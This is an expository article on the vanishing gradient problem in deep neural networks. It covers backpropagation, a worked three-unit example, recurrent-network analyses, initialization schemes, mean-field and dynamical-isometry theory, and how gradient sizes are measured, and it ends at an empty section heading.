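# Vanishing gradients near the input of deep networks, and whether shorter gradient paths help

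## How backpropagation carries a training signal to the first layers

A deep neural network is a long chain of simpler functions called layers. Training adjusts the numbers inside every layer until the network's output comes close to a desired output. The usual procedure, backpropagation, starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers one at a time. The resulting signal can be almost zero by the time it reaches the layers next to the input, in which case those layers barely learn. This is the vanishing gradient problem. Several remedies shorten the route that the signal has to travel.

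### Layers, weights and the loss

Suppose a network has to sort pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. A color picture of 100 by 100 pixels enters as a list of 30,000 numbers. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new list, and each entry of the new list comes from one unit. A unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curved function, the activation function. What comes out is the unit's activation. For a network of $L$ layers,

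$$a_\ell = W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell, \qquad h_\ell = f(a_\ell), \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L,$$

where $h_0 = x$ is the input, $W_\ell$ is the table of weights of layer $\ell$, $b_\ell$ holds its biases, $a_\ell$ its weighted sums and $h_\ell$ its activations. The last list, $h_L$, is the network's output.

The loss, $E$, is a single number that measures how far the output lies from the target. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the letter to *Nature* that made backpropagation popular, used half the squared difference, summed over output units and examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight it takes the partial derivative of the loss, meaning the rate at which the loss changes when that weight alone changes, and moves the weight a little the other way:

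$$\Delta w = -\eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}.$$

The constant $\eta$ is the learning rate. A layer's gradient is the vector of all the partial derivatives for that layer, and the gradient norm is the length of this vector. Under this rule, a weight changes in proportion to its derivative, so a weight with a tiny derivative changes very little at each step.

Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight in one forward pass and one backward pass. One could also estimate each derivative by changing its weight slightly and rerunning the network, but Hanada (2026) points out in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that this takes about a million runs for a network with a million weights.

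### The chain rule, applied from the output back

Backpropagation saves computation by using the chain rule of calculus. If $y$ changes three times as fast as $x$, and $z$ changes half as fast as $y$, then $z$ changes one and a half times as fast as $x$, because the rates along a chain multiply. When $x$ affects $z$ through several chains of intermediate quantities, the overall rate is the sum of the products along each chain.

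Write $g_\ell = \partial E / \partial h_\ell$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the activations of layer $\ell$. This is the error signal at that layer. With the squared loss and one example, the error signal at the output is simply the output minus the target, $g_L = h_L - t$. To move it back one layer, one needs to know how the outputs of layer $\ell$ respond to its inputs. The layer Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, holds this information:

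$$J_\ell = \frac{\partial h_\ell}{\partial h_{\ell-1}} = D_\ell W_\ell,$$

where $D_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes $f'(a_\ell)$ of the activation function at the current weighted sums. The chain rule then gives two formulas for each layer:

$$g_{\ell-1} = J_\ell^{\top} g_\ell, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial W_\ell} = (D_\ell\, g_\ell)\, h_{\ell-1}^{\top}.$$

The symbol $\top$ means that a matrix is flipped over its diagonal, which is needed because the signal now runs from a layer's outputs to its inputs. The left formula gives the error signal for the layer below, and the right one gives the gradient for the layer's own weights. Both use the same $g_\ell$, so nothing has to be computed twice.

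Applying the left formula from the top down to layer 1, and then the right one, gives the gradient of the first layer's weights:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial W_1} = \left( D_1\, J_2^{\top} J_3^{\top} \cdots J_L^{\top}\, g_L \right) x^{\top}.$$

To compute the gradient for the first layer's weights, backpropagation multiplies the output error by $L-1$ layer Jacobians, then by the first layer's slopes, and then by the input. The gradient for the last layer's weights, $(D_L\, g_L)\, h_{L-1}^{\top}$, contains no layer Jacobians.

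A gradient path is a chain of layers through which the signal travels from a loss back to a given weight, and its length is the number of layers it crosses. The plain stack above has one path to each layer, with length $L-1$ for the first layer and zero for the last.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

In a network with one unit per layer, every matrix is a single number. This example has three such layers, no biases, and the logistic sigmoid $f(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ as its activation function. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and its slope is $h(1-h)$, where $h$ is the activation. The input is 2, the target is 0, and the weights are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2.

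In the forward pass, the first unit computes $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ and outputs $f(1) = 0.731$. The second computes $0.8 \times 0.731 = 0.585$ and outputs 0.642. The third computes $1.2 \times 0.642 = 0.771$ and outputs 0.684. The target is 0, so the loss is $\tfrac12 \times 0.684^2 = 0.234$.

The backward pass starts with an error signal of $0.684 - 0 = 0.684$ at the output. The third unit has a slope of $0.684 \times 0.316 = 0.216$ and a weight of 1.2, so its layer Jacobian is $0.216 \times 1.2 = 0.259$. Multiplying the output error signal by this Jacobian gives an error signal of 0.177 at the second unit. The second unit has a slope of 0.230 and a weight of 0.8, so its Jacobian is 0.184 and the error signal at the first unit is 0.033.

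| Layer | Weight | Activation | Slope | Error signal | Gradient of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (output) | 1.2 | 0.684 | 0.216 | 0.684 | 0.0949 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.642 | 0.230 | 0.177 | 0.0298 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.033 | 0.0128 |

The last column is the error signal times the slope times whatever number the layer received. Written out in full for the first weight, with each factor in the order in which it enters:

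$$\underbrace{0.684}_{\text{output error}} \times \underbrace{0.260}_{J_3} \times \underbrace{0.184}_{J_2} \times \underbrace{0.197}_{\text{own slope}} \times \underbrace{2}_{\text{input}} \approx 0.0128.$$

Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.6 and running the network forward again raises the loss by about 0.0012, close to the 0.0013 that the derivative predicts.

At a learning rate of 0.1, the third weight goes from 1.2 to about 1.1905, while the first goes from 0.5 to about 0.4987. The third weight's step is about seven times the first's, though they are only two layers apart. The error signal shrinks more over the same distance, by a factor of 21. The steps differ less because each weight's gradient is the error signal multiplied by the layer's input, which is 2 at the first layer and only 0.642 at the third. Gradients of weights and gradients of activations can therefore shrink by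 different amounts in the same network.

### What it means for a gradient to vanish

If a network had twenty such layers, each with a Jacobian of 0.2, the error signal would cross nineteen of them on its way to the first layer and shrink by a factor of $0.2^{19}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-14}$. Computers often store weights to about seven significant digits, and at that precision a step of this size leaves a weight of 0.5 unchanged.

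Real layers have many units, so each entry of the product of Jacobians is a sum over all the unit-to-unit routes between two layers. Hanada roughly estimates that, with $d$ units per layer and every derivative about $\epsilon$, the gradient $k$ layers below the top is a sum of $d^k$ terms of size $\epsilon^{k+1}$, though there are fewer in effect because terms of opposite sign cancel. With or without this cancellation, the gradient behaves like $c^k$ for some number $c$. It shrinks exponentially with distance from the loss, or "vanishes", if $c$ is below 1, and grows exponentially, or "explodes", if $c$ is above 1. Whether $c$ is below 1 depends on the activation function and the sizes of the weights.

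The difference in gradient size between layers causes more trouble than the small size of any one gradient. Plain gradient descent applies one learning rate to the whole network. A rate that suits the last layers barely changes the first ones, and raising it enough to train the first layers makes the updates to the last layers so large that training becomes unstable.

Weights that barely move during training stay close to their starting values, which are random. Rumelhart and colleagues started from small random weights "to break symmetry", because units that start out identical receive identical gradients and never become different. In one of their experiments, a network had to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was mirror-symmetric, using two units between input and output. The weights started between −0.3 and 0.3. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible inputs, the weights into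 those two units had grown as large as 14.2. The solution depends on their pattern, which is equal and opposite on the two sides of the midpoint, with sizes in the ratio 1:2:4. If the gradient reaching these weights had been a millionth of its size, they would have stayed close to their starting values, and the network's output would have depended on two arbitrary sums of the inputs.

In a deep network with vanishing gradients, the later layers do learn, but from features that are close to a random scrambling of the input. Hanada adds that the scrambling may also destroy information, which no later layer can then recover. The harm depends on the task, since a random transformation can preserve much of the information in the input.

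Gradients do not necessarily vanish in networks of modest depth. Rumelhart and colleagues also trained a five-layer network (they counted the input as a layer) on two family trees, one English and one Italian. Each person was a separate input unit, so the input did not show who was related to whom. Enough of the training signal passed through the upper layers for the weights nearest the input to learn to encode nationality, generation and branch of the family. The network answered correctly on the four facts held back from training.

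### The discovery in recurrent networks

The first analyses of vanishing gradients dealt with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed their activations back into themselves at the next step. Such a network can be unrolled in time, with one copy per step, into a layered network as deep as the sequence is long. Backpropagation applies directly to this unrolled network.

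In a diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, Hochreiter (1991) traced the error back along every route through the unrolled network. Each route contributes a product of slopes and weights. Hochreiter concludes that this product falls or rises exponentially, so some weights hardly change while others change too sharply to settle. He notes that the error can travel far either around the loops of a recurrent network or through many layers of an ordinary one.

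In one of Hochreiter's experiments, a network read one of two sequences, identical except for the first symbol, and ten symbols later had to report which one it had read. At a learning rate of 1, an ordinary recurrent network needed 50,000 training sequences to bring its error below 0.1. Hochreiter then put a second network in front to predict each next symbol and pass on only the symbols it failed to predict, which left just the first. This system reached the same error after each network had trained on 100 sequences. Removing the long gap removed most of the difficulty, at least in a toy task whose filler symbols were perfectly predictable.

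Raising the learning rate to 10 also helped the ordinary network, which then needed only 5,000 sequences. This result is slightly at odds with a later summary of the analysis. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) says that a higher rate does not help, because it does not change the ratio between long-range and short-range error signals. The higher rate probably helped here because the toy task had almost nothing short-range to learn, so a large step had little to disrupt, whereas most tasks have both short-range and long-range patterns to learn.

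In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) trained a single recurrent unit to store one bit, set by the first few inputs, despite the random noise that followed. Training succeeded less often as the sequences grew longer. They then proved that, under the kind of stable storage they considered, a system that holds a bit securely against noise must have derivatives that shrink exponentially with time, which makes it hard to train by gradient descent. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, a follow-up, attributes the difficulty to the product of Jacobians.

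That product differs between the two kinds of network. A recurrent network multiplies by the same weight matrix at every step, though the slopes vary, so any shrinking caused by the matrix is repeated. A feedforward network, the plain stack described earlier, has a different matrix at each layer, and one layer can partly undo another's effect. The shrinking also affects training differently. In a recurrent network, each weight receives a contribution from every time step, so the weights keep changing, though Bengio and colleagues found that recent inputs dominate the direction of change. The first layer of a feedforward network has no such nearby contribution, because its entire training signal must pass back through all the later layers.

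### Why the length of the path is worth questioning

If each layer multiplies the signal by a factor below 1, an obvious response is to send the signal through fewer layers. Engineers can add links that bypass layers, attach extra losses partway up the network, or split the network into blocks that each train on their own loss. Such changes raise the questions of whether shorter gradient paths make the gradients in the early layers larger and whether the network then learns better.

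A shorter gradient path may give the first layer a larger gradient without giving it a more useful one. In the formula for $\partial E/\partial W_1$, the Jacobians scale the error signal and also carry information about how the later layers use the first layer's output. A loss attached directly above the first layer gives a gradient without that long product, and probably a larger one. But following that gradient lowers the nearby loss, which may not be what the final output needs.

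## Why the signal shrinks on its way back

Either the slopes or the weights in a layer Jacobian $D_\ell W_\ell$ can shrink the error signal. Suppose no slope in the network exceeds $\kappa$ and no weight matrix stretches any vector by more than a factor $\rho$. Then the $L-1$ Jacobians between the output and the first layer together stretch the error signal by at most a factor $(\kappa\rho)^{L-1}$. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) give a short proof of this classical bound in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*. If $\kappa\rho$ is below 1, the signal must shrink exponentially with depth. If it is above 1, the bound does not determine whether the signal shrinks, because the actual slopes may be far below their maximum.

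### The slope of the activation function

The logistic sigmoid's slope, $h(1-h)$, is largest at $h = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. With weight matrices of size one ($\rho = 1$), ten sigmoid layers therefore pass on at most $0.25^{10}$ of the error signal, or about one millionth.

Raising a weight to 4 to cancel a slope of 0.25 also reduces the slope, because the weight multiplies the activation on the way forward and a larger weighted sum puts the unit on a flatter part of the curve. The table shows this effect for one unit with no bias that receives an activation of 0.5 from the layer below.

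| Weight | Weighted sum | Slope | Factor on the error signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.149 | 0.447 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.141 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 |

No weight raises the factor above 0.45 in this setting, but adding a bias can. With a weight of 4 and a bias of −2, an incoming activation of 0.5 makes the weighted sum zero and the factor exactly 1. The factor stays near 1 only for activations close to 0.5.

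A unit on the flat part of its curve is saturated. Its output barely changes with its input, so almost no error signal gets back through it. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. It saturates too, but its slope at zero is 1, four times the sigmoid's maximum slope.

Saturation can also set in during training. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, trained sigmoid networks to recognize simple shapes in small images. In a network with four hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the activations of the last hidden layer soon dropped to almost zero, where the sigmoid is flat. They stayed there until about the hundredth pass through the training data, and a network with five hidden layers never recovered.

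Glorot and Bengio hypothesize that early in training the lower layers compute nothing useful, so the output layer does best by relying on its biases and suppressing the activations it receives. A tanh unit's slope is steepest when its activation is near zero, but a sigmoid unit is saturated there, which keeps the gradient from reaching the lower layers just when they need it to become useful. On the nine-class shapes task, the sigmoid network ended with a test error of 82.6%, compared with 27.2% for the tanh network and 89% for random guessing.

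The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. An active ReLU does not saturate however large the sum grows, so the slopes in a chain of active units do not shrink the gradient. An inactive unit blocks the gradient completely. If a unit is inactive for every training example, its incoming weights receive zero gradient, and it can recover only if the layers below it change. In a very narrow network, a whole layer can be inactive for some input, which blocks every gradient path to the layers below.

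### What random weights do to the signal

Real layers have many units, some steep and some flat, and weights of both signs. Training usually starts from random weights, and for these one can calculate what happens to the error signal on average. Unit $j$ in layer $\ell-1$ receives

$$g_{\ell-1,\,j} = \sum_{i=1}^{n_\ell} W_{ij}\, f'(a_i)\, g_{\ell,\,i},$$

where $n_\ell$ is the number of units to which it sends its output, its fan-out. Suppose the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance $\mathrm{Var}[w]$. When one squares the sum and averages over all possible draws of the weights, the products of different terms average to zero, because each contains two independent weights of mean zero. Only the $n_\ell$ squared terms remain:

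$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_{\ell-1}^2\big] = \underbrace{n_\ell \,\mathrm{Var}[w]\; \mathbb{E}\big[f'(a)^2\big]}_{\chi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[g_\ell^2\big].$$

Each layer multiplies the average squared error signal by $\chi$ (chi), which is the fan-out times the weight variance times the mean squared slope. The derivation assumes that the weights are independent of the slopes and of the error signal arriving from above. This is an approximation because the same weights produced the activations in the forward pass.

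Because $\chi$ acts on the square, the length of the signal changes by $\sqrt{\chi}$ per layer. Over 50 layers of equal width, small differences in $\chi$ become very large ones:

| $\chi$ | Squared signal after 50 layers | Length of the signal after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $9 \times 10^{-16}$ | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 117 | 11 |

For sigmoid layers, the mean squared slope is at most $1/16$. Keeping $\chi$ at 1 would therefore require a weight variance above $16/n$ for layers of $n$ units, and weights that large push many units toward saturation.

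### Choosing the weights so that chi is 1

Before 2010, practitioners commonly drew each initial weight uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of units in the layer below. A uniform distribution on $[-a, a]$ has variance $a^2/3$, so $n\,\mathrm{Var}[w] = 1/3$. Even if every slope were 1, each layer would cut the squared error signal to a third.

Glorot and Bengio worked out a better variance for units like tanh that start near their steepest point, where the slope is about 1. Going backward, $\chi = 1$ then requires $n_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{Var}[w] = 1$. The activations on the way forward obey a similar rule. Each weighted sum adds up $n_{\text{in}}$ terms, one for each unit in the layer below (the fan-in), so steady activations require $n_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{Var}[w] = 1$. Both conditions can hold only if the two layers have the same width. Glorot and Bengio's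 compromise uses the average of the two widths:

$$\mathrm{Var}[w] = \frac{2}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}.$$

This gives a variance of $1/750$ for the weights from a layer of 1,000 units to a layer of 500. The squared activations then grow by a third on the forward pass, and the squared error signal shrinks by a third on the backward pass.

In tanh networks with five hidden layers, the new variance cut the test error on the shapes task from 27.2% to 15.6%. The error fell less on standard image sets, for example from 55.9% to 52.9% on CIFAR-10. The old initialization shrinks the activations on the forward pass as fast as the error signal on the backward pass. In theory this leaves the weight gradients equally small in every layer, and Glorot and Bengio's measurements at initialization matched the prediction.

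ReLU layers need a different value. With random weights centered on zero, about half the units are on, so the mean squared slope is $1/2$ and $\chi = \tfrac12\, n_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{Var}[w]$. Setting this to 1 gives the initialization of He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*:

$$\mathrm{Var}[w] = \frac{2}{n_{\text{out}}}.$$

Using $2/n_{\text{in}}$ works equally well, because the ratios of neighboring widths cancel along the network and leave only the ratio between two widths near its ends.

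He and colleagues used the rule to explain why some deep image networks had stalled, as others had reported, when all their weights started with a standard deviation of 0.01. For one such network with ten convolutional layers, in which each unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, the rule calls for standard deviations between 0.021 and 0.059. By multiplying together the factors by which 0.01 was too small in each layer, they found that the gradient reaching the second layer from the tenth was about 17,000 times too small.

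Glorot and Bengio's variance gives $\chi = 0.5$ for ReLU layers of equal width, so the length of the error signal falls to about 1/2,000 of its original value over 22 layers and about 1/33,000 over 30. He and colleagues compared this initialization with their own at both depths on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The 22-layer network learned with either, though it started to improve sooner with theirs, and the 30-layer network learned only with theirs.

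Fixing the size of the gradient made the deeper network trainable, but the extra layers did not improve accuracy. The 30-layer network misclassified 38.6% of the images, compared with 33.8% for the 14-layer network from which He and colleagues had built it. The choice of initialization hardly mattered at 14 layers, where the two methods gave errors of 33.8% and 33.9%.

### How deep a random network can be and still train

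With tanh, $\chi$ depends on how widely the weighted sums spread, because that determines how many units are saturated. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, developed a mean-field theory for this case. It treats the layers as so wide that the weighted sums in each follow a bell curve. If the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/n$ and the biases variance $\sigma_b^2$, the variance $q_\ell$ of the weighted sums follows the recursion

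$$q_\ell = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[f(\sqrt{q_{\ell-1}}\, z)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2,$$

where $z$ is a standard normal random number. In many cases $q_\ell$ settles within a few layers at a fixed value $q^*$, and then

$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[f'(\sqrt{q^*}\, z)^2\big].$$

The same $\chi$ also determines how a small difference between two inputs changes as they pass forward through the network. If $\chi$ is below 1, the difference shrinks from layer to layer until the network responds to all inputs alike. Physicists call this the ordered phase. If $\chi$ is above 1, the difference grows until similar inputs produce unrelated activations, which is called the chaotic phase. The boundary at $\chi = 1$ is called the edge of chaos.

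Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, connected these phases to gradients. A small change to an early weight slightly changes every layer above it. In the ordered phase this change fades before it reaches the output, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is tiny, while in the chaotic phase the change grows and the derivative explodes. They checked this on random networks with 240 layers of 300 units, given MNIST images of handwritten digits. The gradients shrank or grew exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rates.

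The rate defines a depth scale,

$$\xi = -\frac{1}{\ln \chi},$$

the number of layers over which the squared signal falls by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. It is 1.4 layers at $\chi = 0.5$, 9.5 layers at 0.9 and about 100 layers at 0.99, and it becomes infinite as $\chi$ approaches 1. Schoenholz and colleagues then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers from many different starting variances. Networks learned when their depth was below roughly six depth scales, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 alike and for short and long training runs. By that rule, a network starting at $\chi = 0.5$ can have about 9 layers and one at 0.9 about 57. The factor of six is an observation that the theory does not explain.

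At six depth scales, the length of the error signal has fallen only to about a twentieth, which hardly seems enough to stop learning. Size may not have been the limiting factor, and an experiment with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units for each example during training, supports this. Near $\chi = 1$, dropout leaves the size of the gradient stable. But two examples pass through different selections of units, so their activations become less alike with every layer, and their gradients lose similarity at the same rate. The trainable depth followed this loss of similarity. Even very light dropout, starting at 1% of the units, limited it to about 100 layers. A gradient of stable size was therefore not enough for training when similar examples no longer produced similar gradients.

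The theory covers fully connected networks with bounded activation functions. ReLU is unbounded, and in a ReLU network the variance $q_\ell$ may not converge, but $\chi$ does not depend on $q_\ell$.

### Some directions shrink while others grow

A network at $\chi = 1$ preserves the squared length of an error signal on average, but some signals can still shrink a lot. A matrix stretches vectors in some directions and shrinks them in others, by factors called its singular values. If a matrix multiplies squared lengths by 1.9 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, the average is 1, but a signal in the second direction loses 90% of its squared length.

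This unevenness builds up with depth. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated all the singular values of the Jacobian from a network's input to its output, in the limit of very wide layers. The mean squared singular value is $\chi^L$, but with normally distributed weights and $\chi = 1$, the largest squared singular value still grows in proportion to depth. For a 200-layer ReLU network it is about 1,090, so one direction stretches 33-fold. Since the mean stays at 1, most other directions must shrink, many almost to nothing.

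A stricter goal is to keep every singular value close to 1, a property called dynamical isometry. An error signal then keeps its length whatever its direction, and two error signals keep the angle between them. Orthogonal matrices achieve this perfectly without an activation function, because they rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them. ReLU layers cannot achieve it even with orthogonal weights, because inactive units delete part of the signal in each layer. Tanh layers can come close if their weights are orthogonal and small enough to keep nearly all units on the almost straight part of the curve around zero.

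Pennington and colleagues tested the effect on learning with networks of 200 layers and 400 units per layer, trained on CIFAR-10. All the networks started at $\chi = 1$, so their singular values differed in spread but not in average. The nearly isometric tanh networks learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. The ranking was the same under four optimizers, each with its own tuned learning rate. In further tests on orthogonal tanh networks, the number of steps needed to reach about 25% accuracy grew only as the square root of depth. The result is good evidence about the speed of early learning, but weaker evidence about how well a practical network eventually performs, because 25% is a low target and fully connected networks are poorly suited to photographs.

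Learning speed and test accuracy both peaked when the initial weighted sums had a small but nonzero spread, not at perfect isometry. With no spread, every unit works on the straight part of its activation curve, so the layers are linear, and a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can.

### Luck of the draw in narrow networks

The average in $\chi$ also runs over many random networks, of which anyone training a network gets only one. In the limit of infinite width this makes no difference, because all draws behave alike. Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, calculated what happens at finite width for ReLU networks with weight variance $2/n_{\text{in}}$. Let $Z$ be the derivative of one output with respect to one input, and let $n_0$ be the number of inputs. Hanin proved that

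$$\mathbb{E}[Z^2] = \frac{1}{n_0}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Z^4] \ge \frac{2}{n_0^2}\, e^{\beta/2}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{\text{hidden layers}} \frac{1}{\text{width}}.$$

The mean square is the same at every depth, but the mean fourth power, which gives much more weight to extreme values, grows exponentially with $\beta$. Hanin also proved an upper bound of the same exponential form.

For 100 hidden layers of 1,000 units, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the lower bound stays close to its minimum. For 100 hidden layers of 10 units, $\beta$ is 10, and the mean fourth power is at least about 300 times the square of the mean square. The average then depends on a few very large derivatives, while most are tiny. A single bottleneck can be as harmful as many moderately narrow layers, since one layer of 2 units adds as much to $\beta$ as 50 layers of 100 units. For a fixed total number of units, equal widths give the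 smallest $\beta$.

Hanin also reports an earlier experiment with David Rolnick, in which $\beta$ predicted well how many passes through MNIST a network needed to reach 20% accuracy. The theorems hold for fully connected ReLU networks with independent weights. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) is a later study of the effects of finite width.

The logarithm of the signal's length gives a clearer picture of a typical network. Sussillo and Abbott (2014), in *Random Walk Initialization for Training Very Deep Feedforward Networks*, start from the fact that each layer multiplies the length of the error signal by a random factor, so each layer adds a random step to the logarithm of the length. The logarithm therefore performs a random walk. If the weights have the right scale, upward and downward steps balance. The variance of the walk then grows in proportion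 to the depth $D$ and in inverse proportion to the width $N$, so the typical size of the logarithm grows as $\sqrt{D/N}$. For layers without an activation function,

$$\text{standard deviation of } \ln \frac{\lVert g_{\text{first}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{last}} \rVert} \approx \sqrt{\frac{D}{2N}}.$$

With 100 layers of 100 units, the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.71, or a factor of about 2 up or down. With 400 such layers it is 1.41, a factor of about 4. By contrast, under a steady $\chi$ of 0.9 the length falls to 0.005 after 100 layers and to less than a billionth after 400. A steady bias adds the same amount to the logarithm at every layer, so the logarithm grows in proportion to depth. In an unbiased walk most steps cancel, so four times the depth only doubles its standard deviation.

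The cancellation requires each layer to have its own independent matrix, so it does not extend to recurrent networks, which reuse one matrix. Manchev and Spratling (2022) caution in *On the biological plausibility of orthogonal initialisation for solving gradient instability* that the balance is hard to achieve in practice even in feedforward networks. The two accounts are compatible, because different matrices cancel one another's fluctuations but not a scale that is too small in every layer.

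The right weight scale for the walk is also slightly larger than the one that gives $\chi = 1$. The average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average, so at $\chi = 1$ the walk drifts downward. Sussillo and Abbott's fitted formula for ReLU layers implies that, over 200 layers of 100 units, a typical error signal shrinks to about a twelfth of its length even though the mean square stays constant. This is another view of Hanin's result, since rare large gradients keep up an average that most networks fall below. Making the weights 1.2% larger removes the drift at this width. At a width of 1,000, a typical signal shrinks by only about a fifth over 200 layers without this correction.

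Sussillo and Abbott trained networks of up to 1,000 layers with this method, and the best of the 1,000-layer networks made only about 50 mistakes on the MNIST training images. As with the 30-layer network of He and colleagues, a healthy gradient made it possible to train deeper networks, but the added depth brought no clear benefit. With the number of weights held fixed, a network of depth 2 had the lowest training error on MNIST, and on a speech task depths of 16 and 32 were about equally good.

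### Once training begins

All these calculations describe a network before its first update. They assume that the weights are random and independent of the data, and training destroys that independence by fitting the weights to the data. Glorot and Bengio note that simple variance calculations no longer apply once this happens. In their tanh networks with the old recipe, the error signal at first shrank toward the input, but this trend reversed early in training.

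Pennington and colleagues tracked the singular values of their tanh networks during training and found that the initial isometry persisted for some time. The networks that kept it longest also learned fastest and did best on test images. But Sussillo and Abbott warn that, if the learning rates are badly chosen, a network may first use its biases to match the average target, which can quickly undo the careful initial scaling and halt further progress.

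A well-scaled start also does not determine how well the trained network handles new data. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) cites studies in which starting at the edge of chaos did not by itself lead to good generalization. Initialization sets the scale of the signal only once, whereas skip connections and normalization layers affect the signal at every step of training.

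## How gradient sizes are measured and when they mislead

Researchers can measure how a gradient changes with depth by running a batch of examples through the network, backpropagating the loss and recording one gradient norm for each layer. They then average each layer's norm over many batches and plot the averages on a logarithmic scale against depth, where a gradient that changes by the same factor at every layer appears as a straight line. Because the weights change during training, they need to repeat the measurement at several points.

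*Volume-preserving Neural Networks* (MacDonald, Godbout and colleagues, 2019) plots the size of the error signal at each layer of ten-layer networks trained on MNIST and on film reviews. The plots show the base-10 logarithm of each layer's error-signal norm divided by the last layer's. In an ordinary ReLU network, this logarithm fell by about 0.4 per layer toward the input, so each layer passed on about 40% of the signal, and the first layer received about 0.026% of what reached the tenth. In networks built from layers that preserve volume, such as rotations and permutations, the curve was almost level.

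MacDonald and colleagues treat these gradient norms as the amount of learning in each layer, which is more than the measurement shows. They measured the norms once, after three passes through the data, so the results show only the size of the gradients at that moment. The ten-layer volume-preserving networks had similar gradient norms across layers, yet their accuracy was 5 to 10% lower than that of the four-layer ones.

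The measured size also depends on whether gradients are averaged over examples before or after taking the norm. If a weight's gradient is +1 on one example and −1 on another, the average of the norms is 1, but the norm of the average gradient, which determines the update, is 0.

### Five quantities that go by the name "gradient"

Researchers use the word "gradient" for several quantities that can behave differently in the same network.

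| Quantity | Formula for layer $\ell$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Error signal | $\lVert g_\ell \rVert$ | Sensitivity of the loss to the layer's activations |
| Weight gradient | $\lVert \partial E/\partial W_\ell \rVert$ | Sensitivity of the loss to the layer's weights |
| Mean absolute entry | average of $\lvert \partial E/\partial w \rvert$ | Sensitivity of the loss to a typical single weight |
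| Relative gradient norm | $\lVert \partial E/\partial W_\ell \rVert / \lVert W_\ell \rVert$ | Proportional change in the weights under plain gradient descent, per unit of learning rate |
| Weight update | $\lVert \Delta W_\ell \rVert$ | Distance the weights actually move |

In the three-unit network computed by hand earlier, the error signal is 21 times larger at the third unit than at the first. The weight gradient is about 7 times larger, and the weight gradient relative to the weight is about 3 times larger. All three ratios are correct, but how severe the vanishing looks depends on which one is used.

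The mean absolute entry and the norm also give different comparisons between layers of different sizes. If every gradient entry is 0.001, the norm is 1 for a layer with 1,000 by 1,000 weights and 0.1 for a layer with 100 by 100 weights.

### Why weight gradients can stay level

Under the old initialization, Glorot and Bengio's tanh networks started with error signals that shrank toward the input but weight gradients of roughly equal size in every layer. The weight gradients stayed level because the activations shrank on the forward pass as fast as the error signals did on the backward pass.

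Suppose all layers have $n$ units and slopes close to 1, and write $s = n\,\mathrm{Var}[w]$. Each layer multiplies the mean squared activation by $s$ on the way forward and the mean squared error signal by $s$ on the way back. The weights of layer $\ell$ receive activations that have crossed $\ell-1$ layers and an error signal that has crossed $L-\ell$ layers, so

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_\ell}\right)^{2}\right] \approx s^{\ell-1}\,\mathbb{E}[x^2] \times s^{L-\ell}\,\mathbb{E}[g_L^2] = s^{L-1}\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]\,\mathbb{E}[g_L^2].$$

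The layer number $\ell$ cancels. With the old initialization, $s$ is 1/3, and a network of six equal layers gives these values relative to the input and the output error:

| Layer | Squared incoming activation | Squared error signal | Squared weight gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/243 | 1/243 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1/27 | 1/243 |
| 6 | 1/243 | 1 | 1/243 |

Every weight gradient is about a sixteenth as long as it would be at $s = 1$, so a single larger learning rate could make up for the difference.

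As training went on, the weight gradients stopped being level across layers and became larger in the lower ones, especially under the old initialization. Glorot and Bengio suspect that such differences slow training, and their own initialization kept the gradients more even. So the networks that did worse on the shapes task were the ones with larger gradients in the lower layers.

### Changing the scale without changing the learning

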